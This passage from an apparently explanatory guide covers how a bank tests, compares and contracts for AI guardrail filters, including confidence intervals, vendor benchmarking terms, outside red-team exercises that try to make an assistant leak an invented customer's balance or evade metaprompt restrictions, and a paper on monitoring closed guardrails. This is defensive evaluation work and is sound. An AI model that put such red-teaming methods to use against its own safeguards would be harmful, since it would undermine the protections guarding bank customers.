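The classifier took about three times as long as the list at the median and 14 times as long at the 95th percentile. Red Hat sells an AI platform that includes these guardrails, and it ran the test on public messages, so a bank should treat the figures as a demonstration and repeat the test with its own data.

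### From the filter to the whole system

The bank sends the harmful and harmless messages through the filter alone, then through the assistant without the filter, and then through both together. Comparing the three runs separates the filter's effect from the assistant's own refusals.

For the system tests, the bank needs a copy of its systems with invented customers. SecureIQLab plants "canary values", which are strings that exist nowhere else, in its test data. If the canary is one customer's account number and it turns up in another customer's chat, the bank knows the system has leaked data.

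The next step is adaptive testing by an outside firm that the bank chooses and pays. The firm should get the same fee whether or not it breaks anything. It needs a fixed number of days and concrete goals, such as making the assistant reveal an invented customer's balance. The firm should report how many goals it reached, how long each took and whether the attack worked when repeated. The share of attempts that succeed is less informative, because it depends on how many hopeless ideas the testers tried first.

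The product then runs on live traffic for about a month in log-only mode, without blocking anything. The bank should keep transfers switched off during the trial or limit it to staff. Reviewers can check everything the product flags and count how many flags were wrong.

Missed attacks are much harder to count this way. If the product misses 100 attacks in a month, as in the earlier example, they are spread among nearly a million allowed messages. A random sample of 3,000 of those messages has only about a 26% chance of containing a missed attack. Reviewers will find more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold, but the bank still needs its prepared harmful cases to measure detection.

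### How much a small test can prove

A test uses a sample of messages, so its result will differ somewhat from the product's true rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If the bank repeated the test many times with new messages, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

If a product wrongly flags none of 300 harmless messages, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of no errors in 300 messages is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make an error-free result even less likely. After an error-free test of any large size, the bank can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of messages.

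When there are some errors, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate from a small test:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the results, because its intervals are usually too narrow.

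| Result | Measured rate | Likely range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong blocks in 300 harmless messages | 0% | up to about 1% |
| 20 wrong blocks in 400 harmless messages | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 180 of 200 harmful messages caught | 90% | 85% to 93% |

The middle row could be the result for the bank's borderline set. For ordinary traffic, a bank usually needs a much lower rate, so it has to test many more messages. The next table shows roughly how many harmless messages it must test to be 95% confident that the true rate is below a given limit.

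| Wrong blocks found | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 | 2,375 |
| 3 | 775 | 1,550 | 3,880 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 2,100 | 5,260 |

A good product can also fail a small test by chance. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the product's true rate is 0.2%. The product would pass about 75% of the time with 2,100 messages and at most five wrong blocks allowed, and about 94% of the time with 4,000 messages and at most 12 allowed. The larger test is fairer to the seller and no less strict.

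### Repeated runs are not extra scenarios

A tester who runs 20 attack scenarios ten times each gets 200 results, but they aren't independent, because a filter that misses a scenario once will probably miss it again. Suppose it catches 18 scenarios every time and misses the other two every time. The detection rate is 90%, but the useful sample size is 20, so the range for the true rate is 70% to 97%. With 200 independent tests, it would be 85% to 93%.

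Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the useful sample size by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is how strongly those runs resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per scenario and an r of 0.5, 200 results provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

No attack succeeded in the test of Claude Code's safety check that Heaton described, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. Neither limit applies to an adversary who invents new kinds of attack.

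NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates performance on the test's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same questions again gives a more precise estimate of performance on those questions, and can show whether a product gives the same verdict each time. But a bank wants to know how the product will handle future messages, so it gains more from testing new scenarios.

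The same problem arises when several test messages are rewordings of one attack. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests grouping related questions when calculating the margin of error, which makes it wider. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that on small tests, only a more complex method that models the groups directly gave reliable ranges at every sample size tested. A bank without a statistician can give each group a single pass or fail and count groups instead of messages.

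### Comparing two products on the same messages

Suppose Product A catches 180 of the 200 harmful messages and Product B catches 168, at the same false positive rate. Because both products received the same messages, the bank can compare their results message by message. This may reveal a difference between the products even though their separate ranges, 85% to 93% and 78% to 88%, overlap.

| | B caught it | B missed it |
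|---|---|---|
| A caught it | 164 | 16 |
| A missed it | 4 | 16 |

The products agree on 180 messages, so only the other 20 help to show which is better. A caught 16 of those and B caught four. If the products were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and the McNemar mid-p test, which Arawjo recommends for this comparison, gives a probability of about 0.7% for a split at least this uneven. A's lead of six percentage points has a likely range of about 1.5 to 10.

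The bank has to keep the verdict on every message, because this can't be worked out from the totals alone. If A had caught 32 messages that B missed, and B had caught 20 that A missed, the totals would still be 180 and 168, but the probability would be about 10%, which is weak evidence that A is better.

### What sellers' standard terms allow

Some standard terms limit what a customer can do with test results. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available" any benchmark, performance or comparison test they run on its products. The agreement generally caps each side's liability at $1 million or the price paid, whichever is greater, but the cap doesn't cover breaches of the section that contains this ban. A bank should ask for a written exception that lets it show results to supervisors, auditors and advisers.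 The bank has a good argument for one, since Palo Alto Networks' own research team, Unit 42, published a comparison of other companies' filters.

Under its published terms, AWS (2026) allows customers to run benchmarks, but they must give AWS "all information necessary to replicate" the tests and include that information in anything they disclose. They must also let AWS benchmark their own products and publish the results. Read literally, the terms require customers to give AWS this information even for a private test, and it could include the sealed messages. The bank should get written confirmation that it can keep those messages secret. The terms also make test results for preview features confidential, so the bank can't publish them.

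Adaptive testing may need separate permission. The acceptable use policy in an April 2024 version of Microsoft's terms for online services bans attempts to gain unauthorised access by evading the restrictions in metaprompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A jailbreak test can involve such attempts. The outside firm should get the seller's written consent under the current terms before it starts.

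A customer who asks for more can cite the large sellers' own advice. F5's *AI security beyond the model* tells buyers to negotiate the right to run periodic attack exercises and continuous automated tests. It is the web version of an NSS Labs paper that AWS, F5 and Microsoft staff contributed to.

### Turning the results into contract terms

A promise of "industry-leading protection" gives the bank nothing to enforce. The contract should name the test set, the settings and the counts. For the bank's assistant, the terms might look like this:

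| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Detection | At least 180 of the 200 sealed harmful cases |
| Wrong blocks | At most 12 of the 4,000 ordinary messages and 20 of the 400 borderline ones, in the same run |
| Delay | p95 of no more than 300 ms, measured from the bank's servers at the busiest hour |
| Changes | 30 days' notice before a new detector goes live, and 60 days in which the bank can stay on the old one |
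| Retesting | A new test after every change, with the same pass marks |
| Results | The bank may share them with supervisors, auditors and advisers, and publish them |
| Logs | Full records for every check, in a standard format |
| Failure | The seller has 30 days to fix the product, after which the bank can leave and get a refund |
| Exit | 90 days of continued service, an export of all rules and logs, and deletion of customers' data |

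A score at the pass mark of 180 out of 200 supports a claim that the true detection rate is at least about 85%. A product whose true rate is exactly 90% would miss the mark nearly half the time, so a seller may reasonably ask for a lower mark or a larger test set, as long as both sides agree on it before the test.

Standard terms offer much less than this table. Palo Alto Networks promises that its cloud services will perform materially as its published specifications describe. If they don't, it will correct them or, failing that, refund the prepaid fees for the faulty part. A detection rate that appears only in an advertisement may not be part of the specifications, so the bank should add the pass marks to the signed order. The company also disclaims any promise to stop every threat, and no seller could honestly make that promise.

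The contract needs a separate clause on notice of changes. AWS promises only reasonable efforts to warn customers of scheduled maintenance. In its customer agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, it also promises at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function. Neither promise clearly covers an update that makes an existing filter stricter. The NSS Labs paper suggests asking sellers how soon they will check their product against each new version of the underlying language model, and what protection they offer until then.

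The same paper lists what the logs must contain for staff to reconstruct an incident: the original message, the retrieved documents and their sources, the user's identity and permissions, the rules applied and their versions, the model's answer, any changes the product made, the final reply and any action that followed. The bank should try to reconstruct one incident from its trial using the logs to check that nothing is missing.

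The 90-day exit period matters because sellers can cut off access when a contract ends, as Palo Alto Networks' terms provide. During that period, the bank can run a replacement in log-only mode beside the old product and compare the two on the same traffic.

### Checking the product after purchase

Each week, the bank can send the product 100 fixed messages, half of them harmful, and compare the verdicts with the previous week's. A sudden change suggests an update, whether or not the seller announced one, and is a reason to run the full test again. Because the seller's systems receive the same messages every week, these messages are better for detecting changes than for measuring quality. To measure quality, the bank adds new harmful cases every quarter, including any attack that got through.

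Staff should also track blocks, errors and timed-out checks by language and type of request. A button that lets customers report a wrong block is cheap to add, although many will leave without using it. After an update, staff can also run the message-by-message comparison described above on the old and new versions.

Some organisations can't inspect live messages because of privacy promises or contracts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a way to monitor a closed guardrail under those conditions. A second model receives each message and the guardrail's decision, and estimates whether the decision was right. No person reads the message, and the second model needs no access to the guardrail's inner workings.

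The Microsoft researchers ran three downloadable guardrails on 13 public collections of messages and recorded whether each decision was correct. They then used 12 of the collections to build models that predict the guardrails' errors, and tested those models on the 13th. They repeated this until each collection had been left out once. This imitates a move from test data to unfamiliar live traffic.

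| Guardrail | How often it was right | How often the best checker judged its decisions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

A checker that trusted every decision would also get the score in the middle column, so the gain ranged from 11 to 26 percentage points. The best checkers used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, with ten labelled examples. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the best checker found 62% of the errors, and about 74% of the decisions it called wrong were wrong.

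Other versions gave each decision a score, which lets an organisation accept the most trustworthy decisions and send the rest for another check. If it tolerated errors in 15% of the accepted decisions, compared with the guardrails' overall error rates of 33% to 44%, it could accept between 37.5% and 52% of all decisions. The remaining 48% to 62.5% would need the second check.

A bank can't tell from the scores how accurate its guardrail is overall, because even the best-calibrated checker's confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions instead. They also tried a stricter version in which even the checking model sees only a scrambled fingerprint of the message. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, this version could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guardrails'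 decisions.

The method will probably help a bank less than the table suggests. The gains were generally smaller for better guardrails, and the researchers used downloadable models as stand-ins for closed products. Two of the GPT-5.4 checkers did not improve Granite Guardian's results on the only collection made up entirely of harmless messages, and nearly all of a bank's ordinary traffic is harmless. A checker that flagged 5% of correct decisions as errors would raise about 50,000 false alarms in a million messages. The bank could still use the scores to choose which few hundred decisions to check first, if its privacy rules allow it.

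### A cheaper version for a small buyer

A credit union with no data scientists can run a useful test in about a week. It needs 300 real harmless messages, 60 harmful ones, two people to label them and a spreadsheet.

If the product blocks none of the harmless messages, its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. If it catches 54 of the 60 harmful ones, its true detection rate is probably between 80% and 95%. That range is too wide to separate two good products, but it is enough to reject a bad one, because the true detection rate of a product that catches only 30 is probably between 38% and 62%.

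The credit union can ask two employees to spend an afternoon trying to get past the filter, with the seller's permission, instead of hiring an outside firm. It should also keep the assistant from moving money, to limit the damage from any weakness they miss. Several credit unions could pool their harmful cases and share the cost of one adaptive test, if the seller's terms let them exchange results.

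A small buyer has little chance of changing a large seller's contract, but it can pay monthly instead of signing for three years, and rerun the 360 test messages every quarter. *AI Security Buying Questions* suggests asking which advertised features are available now, and whether the organisation already owns the same function in another product. A credit union, for example, may be able to switch on a filter in its existing cloud account and test that first.

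### Signs of a badly run test

- The test contains only attacks, so it can't measure wrong blocks.
- The report gives percentages without counts. A detection rate of 98% could mean 49 of 50 messages or 4,900 of 5,000.
- The seller supplied the messages, or adjusted the product after seeing which ones it got wrong.
- The tester left out messages that caused an error or timed out. A customer whose question times out gets no answer, so these cases belong in the results.
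- The detection rate comes from one setting and the false positive rate from another.
- A language model labelled everything, and nobody checked a random sample.
- The product passed on a later attempt, and the report leaves out the earlier ones. If a product that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, five attempts with new messages raise that chance to 23%.
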